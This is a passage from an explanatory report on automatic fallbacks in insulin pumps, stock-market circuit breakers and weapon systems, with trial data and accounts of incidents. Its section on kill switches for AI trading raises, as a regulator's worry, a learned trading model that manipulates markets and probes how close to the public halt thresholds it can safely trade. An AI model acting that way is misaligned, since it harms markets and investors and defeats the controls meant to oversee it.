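The simplest automatic fallback is threshold suspension. The pump stops delivering insulin when the sensor reading falls to a preset level, often 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L), without needing the patient to confirm. Medtronic's Paradigm Veo pump, available outside the United States since 2009, stops for up to two hours and then starts again.

The time limit bounds the harm from a false trip. If the sensor reads low by mistake while the patient is asleep, the patient in the example misses two units and wakes with glucose about 100 mg/dL too high, which is undesirable but rarely dangerous. Without the limit, the same mistake could withhold insulin until morning.

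Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) tested this fallback in the ASPIRE In-Home trial, reported in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*. They randomly assigned 247 people with type 1 diabetes and frequent low blood glucose at night to use either a pump with threshold suspension or a similar pump without it for three months. The main safety measure was glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months.

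| | With suspension | Without suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 121 | 126 |
| Night-time lows per patient per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Night-time readings below 70 mg/dL | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Glycated haemoglobin at the start | 7.26% | 7.21% |
| Glycated haemoglobin after three months | 7.24% | 7.14% |
| Severe lows (coma, seizure or need for medical help) | 0 | 4 |
| Ketoacidosis | 0 | 0 |

A combined measure of the depth and duration of night-time lows fell by 37.5%, and average glucose did not get meaningfully worse. The difference in severe lows is weaker evidence. All four occurred in the control group, but that would happen about one time in 15 even if suspension had no effect. For one of the four patients, the sensor never read below 76 mg/dL during the event, so a threshold of 70 would not have triggered suspension.

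Medtronic paid for the trial, and its representatives helped collect and analyse the data. The same sensors triggered the suspensions and supplied the glucose results, so a sensor error affected both. Sensor readings differed from reference blood tests by an average of 13.6%, or about 10 mg/dL at the threshold.

After 1,438 full two-hour suspensions at night, the sensor still read below 70 mg/dL in a third of cases when the pump restarted. Two hours later, only 3.9% of readings were below 70, while 26% were above 200. New insulin takes time to act, and glucose was still rising because of the missed doses. Some patients may also have eaten, but the trial did not record whether they did.

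Infusion-set malfunctions can accidentally interrupt insulin delivery. In the suspension group, they caused three episodes of severe high glucose with raised ketones. Bergenstal and colleagues did not attribute these episodes to the suspension feature, but the episodes show why a pump should not stay off unnoticed.

### Predictions and alerts

A pump that waits for a low reading before it stops delivering insulin acts late, because insulin already under the skin keeps working. Predictive suspension therefore stops delivery when the algorithm predicts a low. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and the algorithm predicts 30 minutes ahead, the pump stops at 130 mg/dL instead of 70, half an hour sooner. Stopping sooner causes more unnecessary suspensions, but each can be short if the pump restarts once the algorithm no longer predicts a low.

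The software that suspends insulin no longer has to be built into the pump. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a separate category for software that only suspends and resumes insulin (*Product Classification*). In February 2026, the FDA cleared Medtronic's predictive software as a separate product (*510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026). This software has no screen, so its alerts appear on the pump or in an app.

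Alerts prompt the patient to eat, which actively raises glucose in a way the pump cannot. They can also warn of high glucose. In the trial *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, the recommended settings were a low-glucose alert at 70 mg/dL and a high-glucose alert at 300, with a target of 120. The high alert is more than three times as far from the target as the low one, which makes sense if high glucose becomes dangerous more slowly. But people sleep through alerts, and a patient with very low glucose may be too confused to respond.

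### When the sensor fails

When an algorithm sets the insulin dose, the pump needs another fallback for when glucose readings stop arriving. A train brakes when it loses its air supply, but the pump should not stop delivering insulin, because a missing reading is not evidence that glucose is low and stopping would gradually harm the patient.

Insulin pumps usually fall back to a preset basal rate, which the patient and doctor chose beforehand. Insulet's Omnipod 5 pump switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to an FDA summary republished by Innolitics, a medical-device consultancy. In this mode, the patient receives no more than the preset basal insulin. The pump returns to full automation when a valid reading arrives, without any action by the patient.

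The preset rate is only a reasonable guess. It may be too high after exercise, or when the patient has just taken a large dose for a meal but hasn't eaten it. It is still a better default than continuing the algorithm's last dose, which might have been a response to a glucose peak that has since passed.

Early systems stopped dosing automatically quite often. In *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, a trial in which 36 adults used a research system for 12 days of ordinary life, the system was operational 90.2% of the time, which left patients without it for more than two hours a day. Even so, their glucose was below 70 mg/dL only 1.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% on an ordinary pump with a sensor. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a study at a residential camp in which open-source software controlled dosing 95%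 of the time, but the 16 teenagers who took part presumably had help at hand.

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial system to automate basal insulin, left automatic mode when, for example, it had delivered insulin at its maximum rate for too long or the user had missed a sensor calibration. Returning to automatic mode often required a finger-prick blood test. A substantial minority of users stopped using automatic mode because they were tired of the alarms and tests, much as F-16 pilots said they would switch off a system that took over for no reason.

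Users also cut fallbacks short. In ASPIRE In-Home, the pumps suspended insulin about twice a day per patient, and half of the suspensions ended within about a minute and a half. Glucose cannot recover that quickly, so the patients presumably restarted the pump themselves. Restarting is sensible for someone who has just eaten or knows the reading is wrong, but as a result, a fallback designed to last two hours often ended almost immediately during the day.

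### Neural Simplex in a simulated patient

All of these fallbacks can sit around a learned controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, adapted the Simplex design from aviation to a neural network that sets basal insulin. They tested it only in simulation, on a virtual patient described by three equations:

*Ġ* = −*p*₁*G* − *p*₂*I* + *p*₃

*İ* = −*k*ₑ*I* + (*k*ₐ/*V*)*x*

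*ẋ* = −*k*ₐ*x* + *u*

Here *G* is how far glucose is above a reference level of 7.8 mmol/L (about 140 mg/dL), *I* is the insulin concentration in the blood, *x* is the insulin still under the skin, and *u* is the pump's delivery rate. The other symbols are constants that differ between patients. The backup controller sets *u* to zero. This immediately affects only the third equation, so the insulin in *x* continues to enter the blood and glucose may keep falling.

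The monitor therefore has to look ahead. It simulates the patient with the pump off until glucose starts to rise, and counts the current state as recoverable if glucose stays at or above 4 mmol/L (72 mg/dL) throughout.

1. The network proposes a dose, and the monitor predicts the next state.
2. If that state is unrecoverable, the backup turns off the insulin.
3. While the insulin is off, the network continues to propose doses that never reach the patient. A simulation works out what each would have done, and training penalizes the dangerous ones.
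4. The system then simulates the retrained network's dosing for the next ten time steps. If the monitor would not trip in that time, the network gets control back.

The last step prevents rapid switching between the two controllers. Safety does not depend on it, because the monitor continues to check every dose.

Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, and it tripped the monitor in 250 of the first 400 runs but in none of the remaining 9,600. They also tested the network without its backup from 1,000 starting states. It reached an unrecoverable state from all of them before retraining and from none afterwards.

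A separate experiment with a simulated balancing pendulum shows why the penalty matters. When training replaced each dangerous action with a safe one and the controllers learned only from the replacement, they went on to propose dangerous actions in all 1,000 tests. Controllers penalized for proposing dangerous actions proposed none. This supports the concern that a learned controller may come to depend on its shield.

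The results are little evidence of how the system would perform in real patients, because the monitor used the same equations as the virtual patient. It could also read the insulin in the blood and under the skin directly, while a real system has to estimate both. Phan and colleagues note that a network may perform badly because its training did not match the patient's body. The monitor's predictions would have the same problem in practice.

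The safety envelope also guards only against low glucose. High glucose lowers the network's score in training but does not count as a safety violation, and the equations do not include ketones. By this definition, a pump that never delivered insulin would be safe. A version for patients would need a second limit on how long insulin can stay off, and the two limits can conflict. They conflicted in ASPIRE In-Home whenever the two-hour suspension ended with the sensor still reading low, and the pump's designers had decided in advance that the time limit would take priority.

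### Neural-network dosing in patients

Patients have since tried neural-network dosing in small trials. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) found seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing, two of which tested neural networks that control a pump.

The first, the University of Virginia's Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas, learned from about 4.5 million simulated days of an existing conventional algorithm. TechTarget reports that 15 patients tested it. Each spent 20 hours in a hotel using the network and another 20 using the original algorithm. Glucose was in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. Given the same inputs, the two algorithms' doses differed by an average of only 0.031 units an hour, and the network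 needed about a sixth of the computing time.

The second, AIDANET, uses a network that fits in 11 kilobytes. Six adults used it for a week of normal life and spent another week on their usual systems. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reports 66.4% time in range with the network and 63.3% with usual care, a difference that means little with six people.

Both networks imitate an algorithm that engineers already understood, so the trials tested whether a network can copy a good controller with little computation. They did not test a network that learned its own dosing strategy. The trials were also far too short to measure rare harm. Together they covered about 55 patient-days of neural-network dosing. At the ASPIRE control group's rate of 0.13 severe lows per patient-year, we would expect about 0.02 events in that time, so the absence of any is almost no evidence of safety.

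Some trials used learning in other parts of the system:

- **Detecting meals.** Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, used a network to detect meals and dose for them. It found 83.3% of meals, on average 26 minutes after they began, but about one in six detections was false. A false detection is an error in the dangerous direction, because it can lead to insulin for food that nobody ate.
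- **Predicting lows.** Another trial put a neural network inside the safety layer to predict lows and suspend insulin. Both groups had the same layer, so the comparison cannot show how many lows it prevented.
- **Limiting doses.** In a trial of a learning dose calculator called PEPPER, fixed safety limits constrained a median of 5% of the recommended doses. The calculator did not significantly improve time in range, and the trial ended early because a device it used was discontinued.

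### What US rules require

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets requirements for dosing software that works with separate sensors and pumps. The manufacturer must show that "safe therapy is maintained" when a connection drops and when it comes back. The software must also operate safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds. It may normally use only sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for this purpose.

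The rule lets the manufacturer choose the fallback, such as a preset rate or a suspension, provided the FDA accepts the evidence. This flexibility is reasonable because the best choice depends on the drug and the controller. The FDA also lists failure to give appropriate treatment after a lost connection as a risk in itself, so a manufacturer cannot assume that stopping delivery is safe.

The software must also log its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. After an injury, investigators can use the log to work out whether the algorithm chose the wrong dose, the sensor failed or the pump never received the command.

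## Trading algorithms: halts that use no model of the market

An insulin pump's monitor can predict glucose because insulin's effect on the body is roughly known. Nobody has equations that predict a stock market in the same way, because prices depend on what thousands of traders expect each other to do. Exchanges therefore rely on what Manheim calls a heuristic envelope, a limit that requires no model of the market. For example, a circuit breaker may stop trading after a 10% fall, whether the cause is a war, a typing error or a faulty program.

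Such a breaker will have false trips, because large price movements are often justified. If a drug company's main product fails its trials, its shares may be worth 30% less, and a halt only delays the fall. A broker's program selling by mistake can cause the same fall when the company's value has not changed. A pause gives people time to find out which has happened.

### Limits on orders, securities and the whole market

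US share trading has automatic limits at three levels.

| Level | What trips the limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | An order has an implausible size or price, duplicates another, or would break a credit or capital limit | The broker's system rejects the order |
| Single security | The price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its average over the past five minutes | Trading in that security pauses for five minutes |
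| Whole market | The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous close | All trading stops, for 15 minutes at 7% or 13% and for the rest of the day at 20% |

The band around a single security is also a price limit, since trading can continue only inside it. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) compared price limits with full halts in a simulated market. The two similarly affected a price fall that began with mistaken orders, unless the price limit moved faster than traders cancelled their old orders. In that case, unfilled sell orders piled up at a series of prices and kept the market from recovering.

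Market-wide halts were introduced after October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 22.6% in one day. *Critical Market Crashes* gives the usual argument for them, which is that a halt lets brokers reach their clients, take new instructions and collect more margin, the deposit that covers possible losses.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US markets, reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

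At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, which track the S&P 500 and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The sale took 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell very quickly, bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts among themselves and with others, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though hardly anyone was buying contracts to keep. Standing offers to buy fell to less than 1% of that morning's level.

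At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains how it works. Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level, and each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next order. The safeguard pauses trading if such a chain of sales would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points, about 0.6% at that day's low. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction like the one that opens each trading day then sets the price at which trading restarts.

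Prices steadied after the pause and soon began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold some 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards, much faster than before. Since the selling continued, the pause probably worked by giving buyers time to return. It did so without anyone having diagnosed the problem.

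This is a single event, though, and prices might have turned without the five-second pause. The E-mini had lost more than 5% in under five minutes, and Kirilenko and colleagues describe theories in which buyers step in once the price is low enough to compensate them for the risk. The timing supports the pause as an explanation, but it isn't enough to separate the pause's effect from that of the low price.

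Trading in individual shares was disrupted more severely. Many trading firms had systems that paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong and how much the firm stood to lose. A significant number of these firms then withdrew from the market completely. Sell orders kept arriving, and some could be matched only with stub quotes, which are placeholder prices far from the market that dealers post to satisfy a rule. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000.

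Unlike an exchange's pause, which stops buyers and sellers together, a firm's pause withdraws only that firm's offers and leaves everyone else with fewer trading partners. Pausing was a reasonable safe default for each firm, but it was dangerous for the market when many firms did it at once.

Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, a remedy that aircraft and cars lack. That day they cancelled more than 20,000 trades, all at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m. But the possibility of cancellation was one reason for the shortage of buyers. Firms told investigators they had worried that an exchange would cancel a purchase after they had resold the shares, which would leave them owing shares they did not have.

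The market-wide breaker did not trip because its lowest threshold was then 10%. In June, the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any covered share that moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The current price bands later replaced that rule. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang found in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* that large, short-lived price reversals were rarer under the bands than before single-share limits existed. They compared two periods, so calmer markets in the later one may explain part of the difference.

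*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) counts the flash crash as an AI failure, but concedes that some of its examples may look like ordinary software failures. The fund's program followed a fixed rule about volume, and most systems in the famous trading accidents were also rule-based. These accidents are therefore good evidence about halting fast automation, but only indirect evidence about halting a program that learns.

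### Knight Capital's missing cut-off

The best place to stop a faulty trading program is at the broker, before its orders reach anyone else. The broker Knight Capital had no effective automatic cut-off on 1 August 2012, when it traded 397 million shares by mistake in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

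Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter the function used to determine when an order was complete, and did not retest it. In July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused Power Peg's switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers.

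When trading began on 1 August, that server started Power Peg. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. It sent millions of orders to the market for 212 customer orders.

Several safeguards might have caught this. Before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. A cap on order prices did not cover orders that arrived before the opening. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that showed no limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

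Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, built up at an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so a cut-off linked to the $2 million limit would have tripped almost at once. Instead, technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those as well. A cut-off based on position size would have halted trading without a correct diagnosis of the fault.

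The US rule on pre-trade controls, Rule 15c3-5, had been in force for a year. It requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Knight's first review had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first enforcement action under the rule.

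Disconnecting its order router puts a broker in a nearly safe state, since customers can usually trade through another broker. But the broker still holds whatever it has already bought, and most of a loss like Knight's comes from selling those holdings.

### The halts of 24 August 2015

Limits on single securities can interfere with each other when hundreds of them trip at once. On 24 August 2015, US markets opened sharply lower after falls abroad. Futures on the S&P 500 had already dropped to their 5% limit before the opening, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts that day. Of these, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, mostly exchange-listed funds that hold a basket of shares. Trading in one fund paused 11 times, according to an analysis described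 in an SEC memo.

Such a fund normally costs about as much as its basket of shares, because dealers buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other, which requires a price for both. Nearly half of the funds' underlying shares did not start trading at the New York Stock Exchange's opening, because of safeguards against a disorderly start. Hedge Fund Alpha reports that many dealers stopped trading the funds against their baskets for lack of data. According to Markets Media, the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, told an advisory committee that some funds then traded far below the value of their holdings. The halts had removed the information dealers needed to correct the funds' prices.

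But the halts were only part of the cause. The price of a large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung violently, although all of those shares opened on time. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, by Gerig and Murphy, traces the pauses to a surge in trading and a withdrawal by the firms that normally offer to buy and sell. If so, the halts were at least partly a symptom of the trouble, although they may have prolonged it.

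Improving the band's reference price helped more than changing the threshold might have. Many securities had no opening trade to supply that price. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan*, found that trading pauses fell by more than 75% after US exchanges changed how they set the first reference price in such cases. In *Strengthening U.S. equity*, the New York Stock Exchange suggested reforms including a market-wide halt that trips when too many individual securities have halted. This is a sensible answer to a problem that robotaxi fleets share, since stopping one security or vehicle is safe only if most of the others keep operating.

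The exchanges also plan to start overnight trading in December 2026 and have proposed extending the bands to it in two phases. Fewer people trade at night, so a reliable reference price will probably be harder to obtain.

### China's breaker and the magnet effect

On 4 January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of large companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% move in the index stopped share trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index crossed both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January, it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and its loss reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

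Many people blamed a magnet effect, in which the expectation of a halt pushes the price toward the threshold. An investor who might want to sell this afternoon but expects a halt before then has a reason to sell now. That sale moves the price closer to the threshold, which gives other investors the same reason. In a theoretical model from 1994, the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed that traders who sell early for this reason can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

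China's thresholds were an unfortunate choice because a market that had just fallen 5% was only two percentage points from closing. The corresponding gap in the United States is six points. The US breaker tripped at 7% on four days in March 2020, and the index did not reach 13% on any of them. Still, Chinese investors had other reasons to sell in January 2016, as the currency was falling and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The speed of the second fall looks like a magnet effect, but two days of data are too few to tell how much of the fall that effect caused.

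Studies of limits on individual shares offer far more data, and they disagree.

- **Taiwan.** Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) analysed returns over five-minute intervals. Prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they did so towards the lower one, which does not fit well with a story about panic selling.
- **Tehran.** A study described in *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found a magnet effect in which institutions played a larger part than other investors.
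- **China.** *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) followed trading in all ordinary domestic shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2000 to 2011, in the period before each price hit its limit. It found a cooling-off effect, the opposite of a magnet. The 2018 paper used the same data, added a statistical model of the probability of a hit, and found that cooling-off was stronger for falls than for rises.

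The two Chinese papers share their data, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Looking back from each hit also leaves out shares whose prices came near the limit and then reversed. In addition, a share with terrible news may fall quickly towards its limit because of the news, not the limit. A clean test would need the same shares on the same days without a limit, which no exchange can provide.

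The 2015 paper also found that a share that hit its limit was much more likely to continue in the same direction the next day than to reverse, especially after a fall. This suggests that the limits often delayed a justified price change. A delay may still help someone who needs time to raise cash, but that is a weaker benefit than preventing a crash. *Critical Market Crashes* is also cautious about market-wide halts. It notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and also some of the largest cumulative losses, though a comparison of so few countries proves little.

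### Kill switches for trading by AI

A kill switch lets a firm or an exchange cut off a trading program. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange. India's securities regulator extended the idea to algorithms that retail investors use. Under a February 2025 circular, exchanges tag each algorithm's orders and must be able to shut off one algorithm without stopping the others.

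Regulators' main worry about AI is that many programs will act alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms relying on the same few models or data sources could take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. If each firm responds by pressing its own kill switch, the result could resemble 6 May 2010, with sellers still in the market and most of the buyers gone. A kill switch also cancels only unfilled orders. It would have stopped Knight's router, but the firm would still have had to sell what it had already bought.

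The committee also raised the possibility that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Human traders already do something similar in momentum ignition, an example from Manheim's paper, where a trader sets off a price movement to profit from how other programs react. The thresholds for halts are public, so a learned program could discover how close to them it can safely go, or how to profit by pushing a price over one. An exchange would have to look for this in the pattern of orders, because each order could be acceptable by itself.

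Nobody yet has good figures on how similar firms' trading models are. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI in finance and lacked comparable data. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests. Such a test could run several firms' models through the same simulated market fall to measure how many stop buying at the same moment. No firm can find this out by testing only its own model.

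## Weapons: holding fire, self-destruction and human veto

A mistaken trading halt mostly costs money, but wrongly firing a weapon or wrongly holding fire can kill people. Holding fire in cases of doubt protects civilians and friendly forces from mistaken attacks, but it is not always a safe default, because a ship that holds fire while a missile approaches may lose its whole crew. The enemy will also try to cause whichever error helps them, for example by disguising a target or jamming the radio link needed to call off an attack.

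The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on, even if a person can override it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that governments have not agreed on an international definition. Not all autonomous weapons use AI, and the best-documented accidents involved conventional software.

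### What holding fire costs

The consequences of holding fire depend on the weapon. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it.

| Weapon | If it wrongly holds fire | If it wrongly attacks | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | The missile gets through | It kills the crew of a friendly or civilian aircraft | None once the missile is close |
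| Loitering munition | The target usually escapes | It kills people near the wrong target | Break off, return or self-destruct |
| Mine | An enemy vehicle passes | It kills a civilian, perhaps years later | Self-destruct or run out of power |

Missile defence crews have by far the least time to act. Suppose a radar detects a missile 60 km away, approaching at 1.5 km/s, and the defenders need to hit it at least 15 km out. The missile reaches that distance in 30 seconds. An interceptor that averages 1 km/s takes 15 seconds to get there, which leaves the crew 15 seconds to identify the object and fire.

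A crew can hold fire for the first 14 seconds and still have time to intercept a missile, and the longer radar track may show that the object is an aircraft. If the crew holds fire past the fifteenth second, a missile will get through. A crew that wants time for a second shot has to decide sooner.

A loitering munition can often circle for an hour while someone checks a doubtful target, and if it never strikes, its owner usually loses only the munition. A mine doesn't need to act quickly either. It can't distinguish a soldier's foot from a child's, and it stays in place after the battle has moved on. Holding fire is therefore a reasonable default for most loitering munitions and mines, but not for a missile defence system under attack.

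### The Patriot shootings in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot system uses a ground radar and interceptor missiles to defend an area against aircraft and missiles. Its computer compares each object's speed, height and path with stored criteria, and shows the crew a symbol for the object's type. The system can also send an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. In semi-automatic mode, a person has to approve any shot the computer recommends. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless a person stops it.

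On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not respond to the electronic identification challenge, probably because its transponder had lost power. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

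The UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry gave several causes. The stored criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the types Iraq might have had, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. They had about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

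A person approved this shot, but their main evidence was a symbol from the same computer that had made the mistake. Human approval is a much better safeguard if the person has another source of information, such as a link to air traffic controllers, and enough time to use it.

Two days later, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

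On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning from a mission in an F/A-18. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the events in *Army of None* (2018). The system was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby and could not fire. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system fired immediately, although nobody had ordered it to. There was no ballistic missile. Interference between Patriot radars had probably created a false track, and the interceptors hit White's aircraft instead.

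The standby setting had worked as a human veto, and the order to get ready removed it. A safer design would have required a separate action to fire.

In a summary published in 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged that Patriot had probably stopped all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. Two fatal errors in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, though many of those flights probably never came near a Patriot. But two of the 11 objects that Patriot engaged in these figures were friendly aircraft. A high share of false trips is typical of monitors for rare dangers.

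The task force found that the electronic identification system performed badly, as training exercises had already shown. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. The Army later improved the software that distinguishes types of target. But John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot crews for many years, was still warning in 2017 that their training did not prepare them well enough to supervise the automation.

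### Limits on area, time and target type

Most of the controls that governments discuss are limits a commander sets before launch. A time limit is the simplest to enforce, because a clock needs no outside information. An area limit requires the weapon to know its position, usually from satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can jam or falsify. A limit on target type depends on the weapon identifying targets correctly.

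The trip-point formula for the boiler also applies here. Suppose a loitering munition may operate only inside a square 5 km across. It flies at 50 m/s, takes four seconds to turn away, and its position estimate is accurate to within 300 metres. It must therefore start turning 200 + 300 = 500 metres before the edge, which leaves a usable square 4 km across.

If jamming blocks its satellite signals, the munition has to estimate its position from its own motion, and the error grows over time. If the margin of error starts at 0.5 km and grows by 1 km every half hour, it reaches 2.5 km after an hour. That is half the width of the square, so the munition is no longer guaranteed to stay inside even if it aims for the centre. A designer could use this calculation to decide when it must break off or self-destruct.

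An attack that stays inside the square can still harm civilians, because they can move into it. A truck at 60 km/h can cross the 5 km in five minutes, so a commander who checked the roads half an hour ago knows little about who is on them now. Such limits work best where there are few civilians or where they can't easily arrive unnoticed, such as the open sea.

A weapon can also select targets by a feature that is easy to detect but leaves out information relevant to the decision to fire. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the late twentieth century, searches for radar signals and dives at their source. A radar signal is much easier to recognise than a soldier, but it does not show who is beside the antenna.

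### Abort links and what jamming does to them

An abort link lets an operator call off an attack after launch, but even with a perfect signal it cannot stop an attack in the final seconds. If a munition begins its dive 1 km from the target at 50 m/s, the dive takes 20 seconds. The video might arrive half a second late, the operator might need two seconds to react, and the munition might need three to pull away. An abort would then take 5.5 seconds, during which the munition travels 275 metres, so the link could not protect a person who steps out of a doorway when the munition is closer than that.

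It is harder to decide what the weapon should do when the link fails. If it stops only on receiving an abort message, jamming removes the veto and the attack goes ahead. Jamming stops the attack if the weapon needs a continuous signal to carry on, as a train needs air pressure to keep its brakes off. The second design protects civilians better, but it also lets an enemy protect everything within range of a jammer. An army whose munitions keep failing this way will be strongly tempted to remove the safeguard.

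A compromise is to let the weapon finish an attack on a target that a person has already approved, but not choose a new one. A person still chooses the target but can no longer change it. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones that can follow a chosen target through the last part of the flight without a link. They have also used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable lets the operator abort the attack, but it limits the drone's range and can break.

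In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used munitions, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, that were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator. The panel did not establish that the munitions had killed anyone in this mode.

### Mines that destroy themselves

Self-destruction needs neither a communications link nor an operator. Some short-range defence guns fire shells that explode in the air if they miss, so that they don't land on people below. The law of war rarely sets numerical rules, but it has one for self-destruction in mines. The rule is in the 1996 Amended Protocol II to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately.

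The rule covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. They need two mechanisms:

1. A self-destruction mechanism blows up the mine. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
2. A self-deactivation feature makes the mine inoperable when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. Both mechanisms together must leave no more than one activated mine in 1,000 working as a mine after 120 days.

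If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after a month and up to ten may still work after four months. If the first mechanism fails in 10% of mines, the second may fail in no more than 1% of those, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Building two such mechanisms is less demanding than building one that fails only once in 1,000 times, provided the two don't fail for the same reason. A battery works well as the second mechanism because it runs down even if the timer is broken.

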